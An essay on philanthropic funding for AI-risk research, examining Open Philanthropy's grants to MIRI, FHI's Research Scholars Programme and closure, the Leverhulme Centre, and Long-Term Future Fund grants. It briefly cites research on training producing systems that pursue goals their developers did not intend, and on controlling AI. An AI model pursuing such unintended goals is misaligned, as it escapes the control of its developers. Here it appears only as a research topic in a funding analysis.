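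A defender replied that the right experts did not exist. Specialists in machine learning could judge whether an idea would be practical soon, but they had no special knowledge of AI that nobody had built yet. The field had not agreed on its questions, so nobody could write a call for proposals. If the foundation had announced a large fund for such research, existing teams would have said they were already doing it.

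The critic answered that some standards survive disagreement about methods, or any crank could claim to be ahead of his time. His example was Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which was radical in 1912 but which geologists could have seen was worth pursuing. The critic also thought that many geologists had rejected it without good reason, so the example shows that experts can assess a strange idea fairly but gives a funder little confidence that they will.

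The defender's claim about experts seems to be half right. Many people can judge whether a theorem is correct and was hard to prove, even if the foundation struggled to find an outside reviewer for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, but far fewer can judge whether the theorem makes a catastrophe less likely. Open Philanthropy divided the work along these lines in 2016, with outside academics helping to assess progress and its own advisors also considering relevance. So the critic was asking for something the foundation had already tried, with mostly unfavourable results. The defender, though, was playing down outside expertise in support of a grant whose main stated reason was an outside expert's opinion. A funder may have good reason to discount expert opinion, but it should then do so even when the opinion is favourable.

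The warning about open calls was sound and matches the relabelling that Open Philanthropy reported after the 2015 competition. But it is not a reason to avoid expert review or renewal dates, which a funder can use without announcing anything.

The critic's version of milestones was fairly gentle. A team would first have years of secure funding, and could then satisfy the funder with a single publication of decent impact. Logical induction might have passed, at least with the 2017 reviewer. The test is weak because it measures influence on other scientists, and Soares was clear that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and that MIRI had never meant them to.

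A renewal date can be useful even when nobody has a good measure of success, because someone then has to argue for continuing the funding. The three-year grant had a renewal date of October 2020. But the foundation made a second grant in February 2019, which it raised to $2.65 million that November, and a third grant, of $7.7 million, in April 2020, so MIRI's support was not in doubt when the three-year grant ended. The critic's best point was about this timing, and the absence of experts does not answer it.

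### Research that donors could not read

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) dates the start of this practice to early 2017, several months before the larger grant.

The main worry was that a good theory of controllable AI might also help people build powerful AI sooner. Soares compared two earlier advances. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation but does nothing to speed it up, so its inventors could have published it without that risk. Probability theory, however, became central to machine learning. MIRI could not tell beforehand which of the two its own ideas would resemble. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely in meetings where everyone knew the ideas would stay in the room, and keeping work private would save them the time spent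 explaining half-finished ideas to strangers.

Soares acknowledged that this policy would make it harder to raise money, because prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. He said MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because of this and other drawbacks. One change since then was that money had become less of a constraint. Unrestricted funding thus made secrecy financially feasible, a side effect that neither side in the general argument tends to mention. If MIRI had promised papers in return for a project grant, it would have had to negotiate with its funder before adopting the policy.

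Larks, who prefers to judge organisations by their output, had hardly any new output from MIRI to judge. He thought that refusing to fund private research would push researchers to publish dangerous results for money, but that funding it on trust would invite abuse, since an organisation might also be silent because it has produced nothing, or because its staff enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets. He considered relying on people of exceptional moral character, but did not think that MIRI's staff, or those of many other organisations, met that standard. A more practical idea was for large donors to read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else.

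Open Philanthropy had already done this once, on a small scale, when Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction in confidence. But its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry for 2019 mentions no review of the private research. It says that the foundation saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's note on the $7.7 million grant explains the decision in almost the same words. Yet the original problem, that outsiders could not evaluate the research, had surely become worse now that most of them could not see it.

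Some readers thought Larks was making too much of this. One pointed out that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public. That is largely true, but the reviewer of logical induction had checked that work, and the foundation gave $3.75 million mainly as a result. A researcher whom MIRI funded suggested that donors should judge the public output and treat the private part as overhead. This works if the public part is worth the whole cost. If it isn't, the donor has to guess at the private work from the public work, and MIRI itself warned in 2020 that its public research was unrepresentative. MIRI's yearly assessment of its own work also left out research that it did not expect to publish soon, and its *2018 in review* (2019) compared only the published work with the predictions.

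MIRI's spending was also growing. It spent $1.65 million in 2015. Larks put its planned 2019 budget at around $4.8 million, and reported a year later that it had spent $6 million. According to MIRI, spending peaked in 2020 at $7.7 million, more than four times the 2015 figure.

### What MIRI said in 2020

In the private research it began in 2017, MIRI tried to find new foundations for AI. Developers train today's systems by gradient descent, adjusting a program's internal numbers little by little until it performs well. MIRI feared that nobody would understand the result well enough to control it, so it wanted a method that was transparent from the start. In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

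By December 2019, MIRI was describing its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced the $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, its largest grant so far, which together with the rest of an earlier grant would cover about 60 percent of its predicted budget for two years. Eight months later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments.

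This does not by itself prove the 2016 reviewers right, because they had read the older mathematical research, which MIRI continued and partly published. Nobody asked them about the new research. They might well have been unimpressed by it too, since the two lines of work were closely related and Soares had said that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably feel the same about the new work.

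Open Philanthropy might have found out sooner, since the remark of December 2019 was public and the foundation made its largest grant four months later. Larks gave the remark little weight because he thought organisations' reports on themselves mainly show how good they are at selling. One commenter replied that an organisation trying to sell itself would hardly have chosen to sound so gloomy, and the commenter turned out to have the better argument.

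Open Philanthropy could probably have learned more in private. Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI had its own models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a confidential list of these feats, with rough dates, and then asked in 2019 how many MIRI had achieved. This would have met the objection that outsiders can't write milestones for such work, since MIRI's own researchers would have written them. The researchers could still have explained away a missed date, and the foundation might have given the money anyway because it valued other things about MIRI.

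MIRI's admission of failure is some of the better evidence for general support, because no outsider could have detected the failure and MIRI could have kept reporting steady progress. Its finances made the admission easier. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year and about $2 million from others, and it was not holding a fundraiser. MIRI could keep the money for whatever it tried next, whereas a researcher on a two-year project grant who reports failure after eight months may lose the remaining sixteen months of salary.

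However, this is one organisation, and its leaders had published unflattering assessments of their own work for years. They might have been just as candid under a stricter contract. MIRI also said that the research had failed but disclosed very little about what it had tried, so other researchers could not learn which paths to avoid or check which of Soares's three explanations was correct. A funder who pays for exploration is paying largely for that knowledge. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, which is a lot for a negative result that hardly anyone else can use, although an unknown part of the money went on other work.

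### From mathematics to a public campaign

MIRI scaled back its technical ambitions in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for a new strategy, and then turned to policy and public communication. In 2018, however, Soares had stressed that MIRI's aim was research and not outreach of any kind. By December 2025, according to MIRI (2025), one team was warning the public about AI that surpasses humans, another was working out how governments could halt its development, and MIRI supported only "a small amount" of technical research on controlling AI. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the governance team had helped to draft an international agreement.

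MIRI credits the support it received in 2020 and 2021 with letting it go six years without a fundraiser. So money that donors had given to a mathematics group also helped pay for turning it into a campaigning group, which general support allows. Open Philanthropy may have had mixed feelings about this, since its staff had complained in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic style sometimes made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. But they had also funded MIRI partly because it had done good in ways they would not have predicted and might do so again, so they had little ground to complain when it did something unexpected.

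Donors still support MIRI. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to need about $8 million in 2026. Its 2025 winter fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a further $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. With these gifts, MIRI roughly tripled its reserves.

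In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked which of its past projects had been "home runs", which had been justifiable failures, and how MIRI could tell. The results of the new work are at least easier to see than those of the old. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI says that several members of the US Congress found it valuable. But MIRI also says that media coverage is not the goal and that it is too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. One of the people it hoped to hire in 2026 would measure which of its arguments work.

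## Two broad university centres: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

MIRI's plans were vague, but its researchers all worked on one problem. Two university centres come closer to the team that critics have in mind, because their subjects were also broad. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford studied almost anything that might affect humanity's distant future and had about 40 staff at its largest. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge received a ten-year grant to study the opportunities and dangers of AI. Nick Bostrom directed FHI and led the Oxford branch of the Cambridge centre.

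### An institute for big questions

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from the technology writer James Martin, who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. According to *The misfit prodigy*, only a small portion of this went to the institute, which Bostrom remembered as "a little space" where people could work full-time on big-picture questions.

Most of the public record of the next 19 years comes from the institute itself. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, tells its history as someone who worked there, and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He gives these main sources of money:

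| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
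| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

(The Future of Life Institute's money presumably includes the $1.5 million centre grant.)

In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve the abilities of healthy people. The researchers completed the promised "deliverables" and tried to protect some time for questions that interested them more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg admits that they may have done a fair amount of this to satisfy grants, and that the spread of topics caused some concern about a lack of focus.

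He quotes an online comment in which a member of the institute responded to that concern. The member blamed much of the lack of focus on a shortage of unrestricted money, saying that researchers had to apply for whatever academic grants existed and then do the less relevant work those grants required.

This is almost the reverse of the usual complaint about broad teams. An academic grant has a well-specified topic and outputs, but a team funded by five of them works on five topics that other people chose, so specific grants can make the team as a whole less focused. The argument is convenient for someone who wants unrestricted money, though, and later events support only half of it. When FHI got that money it stayed broad, with groups on AI governance, biosecurity and the ethics of future populations, while Sandberg himself tried to work out the physical limits on what a future civilisation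 could achieve. But by then the researchers were choosing the topics themselves.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 funding covered AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of which actions matter most in the very long run. Open Philanthropy had wider interests, but a donor who cared only about long-term AI risk would have paid for much other work too.

### How the researchers chose their work

In April 2006 Bostrom described the institute's agenda as "opportunistic", meaning that it would take up questions that people could analyse and where new insight would most improve humanity's prospects. Ten years later the institute looked for questions that were critically important and unduly neglected, and that somebody had at least some idea how to make progress on. Researchers mostly settled on topics by talking to each other and held very few planning meetings. Once there was enough money, they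 could set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy.

Around 2010 FHI began to wind down its work on enhancement. The subject still attracted academics and the public, but its likely effects over the coming years looked small next to those of AI and global catastrophes. The researchers noticed that the question had become less valuable, and most of them moved on without a funder telling them to, which is what defenders of free teams hope for. Some, including Sandberg, carried on with related work.

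Bostrom's best-known book also came out of a change of plan. In 2009 he began a book about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its potential. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that helped to bring in much more money. His colleague Toby Ord eventually published a general book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, in 2020. A grant with a strict timetable would have given Bostrom a reason to keep the AI chapter short, though a sensible funder might have let him change the plan. He had also been thinking about AI risk for years, so he might well have written the book somewhere else, if more slowly.

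Other unexpected results helped less with long-term risk. The programme on future technology led to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's widely cited estimate that 47 percent of jobs may be at risk from automation. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers endanger the whole industry by relying on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg thinks this work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed it on to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

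FHI's one firm control was over who stayed. Oxford made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, so the institute hired people for two or three years and then decided whether to keep them. Sandberg guesses that it offered an extension to about 30 percent. Researchers were free to choose their topics but had no assurance of staying. The institute watched people work for two years before judging them, which is far more than most funders see. But it judged them by its own taste, so if all the senior staff had the same blind spot, they would tend to keep people who shared it.

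### The Research Scholars Programme

In 2018 FHI started its Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which paid promising people for two years while they worked out what to do. Critics accuse broad teams of funding this kind of undirected research time, and FHI offered it openly. The institute had found that many applicants for its ordinary jobs were attached to a narrow topic and not very interested in connecting it with anyone else's research.

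*Research Scholars Programme*, the Future of Humanity Institute's web page for applicants, recommended the programme to people who had many ideas and were unsure which to pursue. It advised anyone with a clear long-term topic to consider working on it immediately, for instance in a doctorate. Applicants listed questions they were curious about and described two possible projects in about 350 words each, including their biggest concerns about them. Those who did well went on to a trial task and an interview. Successful applicants did not have to carry out either project.

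A proposal normally shows how an applicant thinks and commits them to a piece of work. FHI used proposals only for the first purpose. It could reject people who were unable to describe a sensible project, but it didn't hold the people it accepted to plans they had made before they arrived.

The scholars had supervision, but they could ignore much of it. Each met a personal adviser every fortnight. Four times a year they could spend six weeks on a project under a supervisor. Every quarter they reviewed their progress with an advisory board they had chosen themselves. In the second year they chose a larger project of three to six months, meant to produce something tangible. Otherwise they divided their time as they liked between research, study, practical work and planning, and some did work that was not research.

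The programme's manager reported in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, a review from August 2020, that nine people started in the first year out of about 150 applicants, and ten in the second out of about 250. Just under half of those chosen were strangers to everyone on the selection committee before they applied, and the manager had spoken only once with about half of the rest. These proportions are from memory, but they are some evidence against the suspicion that unrestricted money goes to friends.

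Open Philanthropy paid for most of this. Its 2018 funding covered the programme's costs until 2021, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*. Nick Beckstead, the programme officer, who had co-written an FHI report in 2014, hoped the money would help talented new people enter the field. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy added $1,586,224 for future scholars. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* explains the sum in almost the same words it used for the MIRI grant a month earlier. If the money was for the eight people FHI planned to take next, for two years each, it came to about $99,000 per scholar per year. That is almost exactly what the foundation in the invented example pays for a researcher on the broad team.

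### What the scholars produced

FHI listed 15 pieces of research that its scholars had co-written, and said it had chosen them partly to illustrate different kinds of success. Judging by the titles, at least eight concern AI. One of these, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), examines when training might produce a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. One of its five authors was Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, so FHI's and MIRI's donors could both claim some credit for it. The rest of the list covers subjects such as engineered diseases and how to act when unsure which moral theory is right.

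Scholars also ran summer schools, wrote forecasting software, and advised the Mexican government on its AI strategy. When the pandemic began, several switched to working on it. Some advised the Czech and British governments, and some helped write a paper in *Science* on how well different restrictions had worked in 41 countries. Sandberg reports that a forecasting website set up by FHI researchers reached 10,000 users a day. The programme also counts the website among its successes.

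A researcher with milestones to meet on another subject would have found it much harder to switch within weeks. The freedom to switch was clearly useful to the world in this case. But money given to reduce long-term AI risk would have gone towards epidemiology, perhaps when the donor was most tempted to approve of the change.

### What it did for their careers

The programme was mainly for training, so its papers may be the wrong thing to judge it by. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the first ten people to leave. Three would work for FHI, one as the programme's new manager. A fourth had a doctoral place at Oxford and an affiliation with FHI. The others were going to a research centre on emerging technology, Oxford's new institute for AI ethics, a master's degree in economics, and a new research organisation that Ozzie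 Gooen would run with a $200,000 grant.

Most of these are jobs or courses that a funder worried about the long-term future would be pleased to see. But they are only first steps, and where FHI was the new employer, the hiring partly reflects the good opinion it already had of these people. Anyone who won one of nine places from about 150 applicants probably had other good options.

The August 2020 review gives the scholars' own views, quoting about 11 of the 19. The manager selected the prompts, lightly edited the answers, and warned that the sample was probably not representative. Scholars often said they liked the freedom best, and one called joining the best career decision available at the time. Another felt that joining had done much more for personal growth and soft skills than for "my career or altruistic impact".

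Several scholars found the lack of structure difficult. One had written a mathematics thesis with hardly any supervision and expected to manage. But a mathematical proof is either valid or it isn't, and a supervisor had at least told the scholar which theorem to prove. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and had little experience in judging whether a paper was good or progress was too slow.

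This is a problem for the defence of free time, which relies heavily on researchers noticing before anyone else when their work is going badly. Someone with ten years in a subject may do so, but a beginner who has just changed fields may be the last to notice. FHI gave beginners more structure in its six-week summer fellowship of 2020, where each of the 27 fellows had a mentor and a research project by default, according to *Review of FHI’s Summer Research Fellowship 2020*.

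### How the organisers measured success

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotton-Barratt (2020) said he had begun with an implicit idea of how the programme would do good. He was fairly sure that something like it would be valuable, and wanted to try it to find out what would work. He worried that people follow the written version of such an idea even though it is often worse than the intuition behind it. He also thought he might be too reluctant to write things down.

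Cotton-Barratt's methods for measuring results were better than this suggests. The organisers tracked where scholars went, asked them what they would otherwise have done, and compared them with some people who had narrowly missed joining. That comparison is about the best evidence anyone could collect on what free time adds, short of choosing between good applicants by lottery. But there were so few scholars that publishing the evidence might have exposed individuals. Cotton-Barratt had no plans to publish it, although he liked the idea of releasing summaries later.

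He also said that in the case of failure, the scholars would seem to be doing fairly good things but would, on average, have done more elsewhere, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation. The list of 15 papers could look the same whether or not this had happened. Open Philanthropy may have seen more in private, but other donors could not tell this failure from success.

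### Why the institute closed

FHI had difficulty spending its largest grant. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* puts the July 2018 awards at up to £13.4 million over three years, with part of the money conditional on successful hiring. According to Good Ventures, the largest parts besides the scholars programme were for keeping and recruiting staff in biosecurity and AI governance. But the institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether. Sandberg says a large part of the grant remained unspent.

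The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. FHI lost lead researchers and especially junior ones. The AI governance group, which had grown into the institute's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became GovAI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Sandberg recalls that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account.

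FHI doesn't seem to have closed because its research lacked focus. The years just before the freeze were in many respects its high point. Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861 for FHI's scholars programmes, and GovAI did well once it was outside the university. If scattered research had been the problem, funders would probably have lost patience before the university did.

Still, the institute's loose way of working probably contributed. Its leaders gave little weight to structure and process, which suited a handful of people but not 40, and Sandberg thinks they "somewhat failed" to change as it grew. He also says they put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would react to a message. FHI's breadth made things harder too, because a philosophy faculty had little use for senior people from other disciplines and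 FHI found it nearly impossible to hire them. But Sandberg was on one side of this dispute, and the faculty might explain it differently.

The lesson for funders is mostly about arrangements with the host university. A written agreement with the faculty about who would process new appointments, and how quickly, might have helped FHI spend £13.3 million, whereas a detailed research plan would not have. Open Philanthropy's condition about hiring protected some of its money but did not remove the obstacle to hiring. Open Philanthropy also gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through a separate charity, presumably so that staff could do some things without going through the faculty.

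### The Leverhulme Centre

The Cambridge centre started with the secure long-term funding that FHI mostly lacked. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, gave the university £10 million for ten years. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) names the philosopher Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as the centre's leaders. The centre also had branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell.

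That works out at £1 million a year for work at four universities, whereas FHI was promised more than £4 million a year in its 2018 award. But Sandberg concluded from his experience that it matters more for funding to be long-term and loosely restricted than large, and by that standard the Leverhulme grant was better.

The university's case for the centre was largely about the distant future. Its announcement raised the prospect of human-level AI within the century, followed by machines much more intelligent than people (University of Cambridge, 2015). Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* promised a decade of research into "the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence". However, CSER announced that the centre would study opportunities and challenges "both short and long term".

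The projects reflected the wider aim. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* names six from the centre's website at its opening in 2016:

- How science and values bear on the future of intelligence
- Responsible innovation and public policy
- Value alignment
- The different forms that intelligence can take
- Whether governments could regulate autonomous weapons
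- AI systems as agents and as persons

Only value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people actually want, is clearly about the risk from much more capable systems. Autonomous weapons could be dangerous with far less intelligence, and the other four could concern either the present or the distant future. Titles are a poor guide to what researchers do, and they don't show how the centre divided its money, so any precise figure for the share spent on long-term risk would be a guess.

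The distinction between short-term and long-term work is contested. In a 2020 preprint, Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of the Leverhulme Centre argued that it mixes up several questions, such as how capable a system is, how certain its effects are and how large they might be. A study of how today's hiring software could entrench inequality for generations is long-term in one sense, but a funder worried about machines that outsmart everyone would not count it as long-term work.

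The centre had announced both aims from the start, so it would be unfair to accuse the university of using the prospect of superintelligent machines to raise the money and then spending much of it on other things. But the centre's description of itself was so broad that if it had dropped value alignment in its second year, the remaining five projects would still have fitted.

The centre describes breadth as part of its purpose. It set out to build "a new interdisciplinary community of researchers" with links to engineers and policymakers, according to the Centre for Science and Policy, another Cambridge organisation. The Leverhulme Trust may have got what it wanted. But someone who cared only about long-term AI risk would have done better to fund the alignment project alone, unless its researchers gained a lot from having the others nearby. An evaluation could show what became of each project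 on the 2016 list, but nobody seems to have published one.

The ten-year grant ran out in December 2025 if counted from its announcement, or ends in 2026 if counted from the centre's opening. In August 2026 the Centre for Science and Policy still described the Leverhulme Centre as active, with early-career fellows among its members. The Leverhulme Centre therefore seems to have outlasted FHI, although a directory entry is weak evidence and does not show who will fund the work after the grant.

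### The survivor problem

Defenders of broad centres can cite *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice*, GovAI and several former junior FHI researchers who have done well, but this list includes only the successes.

Suppose 100 researchers each get two years of free time and five do something outstanding. A list of those five doesn't show whether the other 95 did solid work or nothing at all. Now suppose 100 equally promising people narrowly missed a place, and four of them also did something outstanding. The programme then accounts for about one of its five successes. Famous alumni show that excellent work is possible under free conditions, which hardly anyone denies. Finding out what free time usually yields requires following the whole group and comparing it with similar people who didn't get a place.

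Sandberg's guess is that FHI offered to extend about 30 percent of contracts, which is the closest thing to a figure for everyone there. A list of famous names leaves out the other 70 percent, though they were not all failures. The institute could not always afford to keep people, and some of them may have done excellent work in their first two years.

The same problem arises for whole centres. Sandberg remarks that many institutes promise to pursue the big questions across disciplines but rarely do. If so, a funder who receives a proposal for a new one should expect it to resemble those institutes rather than FHI. A colleague he quotes thought that nobody could reproduce FHI by copying its organisation, because it had depended on a few rare people and their way of thinking. This is a good reason to give such people freedom once a funder has found them, but a much weaker reason to give it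 to a team that has yet to hire most of its members.

Defenders can reply that rare successes may be enough. Suppose that each broad centre costs £5 million and one in twenty does as well as FHI. The funder then pays £100 million per success, which might be a bargain if the success substantially reduces the risk of a catastrophe. If only one in two hundred does as well, the funder pays £1 billion per success. The argument depends on the success rate, which nobody appears to have estimated. Cotton-Barratt's comparison with people who narrowly missed joining could have supplied a small part of that estimate, but a very rough one, because there were only 19 scholars in the first two years.

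## Small grants that buy individuals' time

The Research Scholars Programme gave a group of people free time, along with an office, advisers and a university setting. If free time is the main benefit of a broad team, a funder could pay for individuals' time without funding the rest. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donors' money, has often done this since late 2018. A handful of managers choose its grants and publish unusually frank reasons for them.

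Most of the grants are small. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report covers a round in which 21 grantees shared $875,150, an average of about $42,000 each. Some ran workshops or worked on pandemics, but many were individuals who wanted to study AI safety or research it independently.

### Paying for the person

Alex Turner received $30,000 through one of the 2019 grants. He was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching, and he wanted to spend one or more terms on research instead. He studied how to limit an AI's side effects so that, for example, a machine told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone. He had already proposed a method and knew which problems he wanted to work on next.

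Oliver Habryka, the manager who explains the grant in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems. He supported Turner because Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early and started on hard problems before he had finished preparing for them. Habryka also relied on the judgment of other researchers who liked the direction, and thought he would not have recommended so large a grant without it.

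The fund paid Turner again in 2020 and 2021, and by 2023 it had approved $220,000 for another year. Habryka still disagreed with most of the research directions Turner chose, but he counted these grants among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner's results had shown Habryka that he was at least partly wrong, and he thought it more important to encourage work that could do this than work whose effects he could predict. This is one manager's opinion of a researcher he had backed, but it shows that a funder can miss valuable work by supporting only plans it believes in.

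Other grants had hardly any plan. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report describes a $23,000 grant for Stag Lynn to spend a year improving his skills in subjects such as programming and game theory. Alex Zhu, the manager responsible, was not yet clear what projects Lynn would pursue, but recommended the grant because he thought Lynn was smart, productive and altruistic, and had done useful work before.

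Lynn was living with Zhu at the time. Zhu disclosed this and added a second manager's opinion. He disclosed a personal connection in three of the four grants he wrote up in that round. People in a small field know each other, and these connections don't show that the choices were bad. But a manager who judges people will be most confident about those he already knows, and an equally able stranger may have only a proposal to offer.

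David Manheim received money first as an individual and later for a team. In August 2019 the fund gave him $30,000 for two or three months' work on how companies and states affect the risks from AI. Habryka was not excited about the project, but he trusted Manheim's judgement and told him to work on whatever he thought best. That trust depended on Manheim's habit of publishing his thinking, and Habryka would be fairly hesitant to recommend such a grant again if Manheim suddenly stopped.

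In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $80,000 to a group led by Manheim and Daniel Eth to map how the uncertainties about advanced AI combine to create risk. Eth was a guest manager of the fund but took no part in the decision. The application listed seven people, so an equal split would have given each about $11,000. Two more people worked on the project with salaries from elsewhere. Habryka found the project vague and was particularly hesitant about "relatively unfocused proposals for teams as large as this". His best guess was that the grant would give several promising researchers more time to think about AI risk in a relatively unconstrained way.

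That is the standard complaint about broad teams, though he recommended the grant anyway. But this group was more focused than his remark suggests. The members were all working on parts of one map, and they had promised a series of posts, an interactive model for calculating probabilities, and interviews or surveys to find out what experts believed.

Manheim, Englander and colleagues published at least eight posts whose authors and aims match the application. The introduction to the series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, calls the model preliminary. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a first software version that can take in probability estimates. The posts and at least the beginnings of a model seem a decent return for $80,000, although other employers paid for some of the work and nobody seems to have measured whether the model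 changed anyone's decisions.

### How the early grants turned out

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out what the fund's early grants had achieved. He covered the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. For each of the other 23, he briefly searched Google and two online forums and judged whether it had done what it was meant to do.

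| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little known to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations, and six disappointed. Very little information was available about the other six, and if all of them had succeeded, the success rate would be 74 percent. Sempere puts the rate at 30 to 40 percent, which is lower than the 48 percent from his own count but close to the successful grants' share of the money. At first he took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that several people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

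Calling a grant "successful" is also a modest claim. Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, did better than expected, with his average audience rising from about 20,000 views to 107,000. But Sempere says the value of the videos probably depends on whether they produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which is much harder to measure. He did the assessment alone and kept nearly all the individual verdicts private to spare the grantees, so outsiders can't check them. Several grants, such as one for a community centre in Moscow, also had little to do with research.

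Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to have performed significantly better. This supports Mowshowitz's recommendation to pay people with a track record, but doing so favours those who can afford to work unpaid first. When a reader asked whether definite plans had helped, Sempere replied that most individual researchers had done well and that those who hadn't seemed to have had less definite plans, though some people with loose plans had also done well. This only weakly supports the critics of vague proposals, because Sempere had not seen the applications and warned that he might be calling plans vague because they had failed.

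At the end of 2022 the fund's managers raised their bar for funding because less money was available for work on the long-term future. In 2023 they used their scores for past applications to calculate that the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. The calculation assumes that they scored consistently over time. It shows that more than a quarter of the grants were marginal enough to depend on how much money donors were giving at the time. It doesn't measure how many grants failed, and some of those below the new bar may have turned out very well.

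### Work that nobody can specify yet

Sempere could at least compare results with a stated purpose. A participant in an online debate about what kinds of people AI safety needs argued that the most needed research has no stated purpose yet, because the field needs new approaches to its central problems and nobody can describe an approach before finding it. The participant cited the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, which supports doctoral students working on AI safety and required "a technical specification of the proposed research". Only people who already had an approach could write one, so the requirement would turn away the people the participant wanted to fund, or tempt them to describe a safer project than the one they had in mind.

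A grant-maker replied that this sounded like a case for more exploratory doctorates, which offer several years of funding and some supervision. The participant thought that would work only for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their supervisor's. The participant guessed that one or two of the roughly dozen professors on a list of possible supervisors would happily support truly exploratory work. There was also doubt in the debate about just giving stipends to able young people, who might lack mentors, useful feedback or access to the most advanced models.

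The argument seems right about what a specification excludes, but it doesn't show that the excluded work is any good. Someone with the beginnings of a deep idea and someone with no idea may write equally vague proposals. The funder needs another way to tell them apart, such as earlier work or a sample plan that the applicant doesn't have to follow. The argument also depends on the assumption that existing approaches will probably fail. A funder who thinks some of them are promising loses less by asking for a plan.

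Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS a grant to pay for exploratory work without having to judge each idea himself. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he says that AI companies and his own training programme, MATS, already support more applied research. PIBBSS supports research that might help only in the worst cases, where the usual methods fail. Kidd also wanted more people who can connect theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought a programme to train them should ideally last 12 to 24 months, but MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension.

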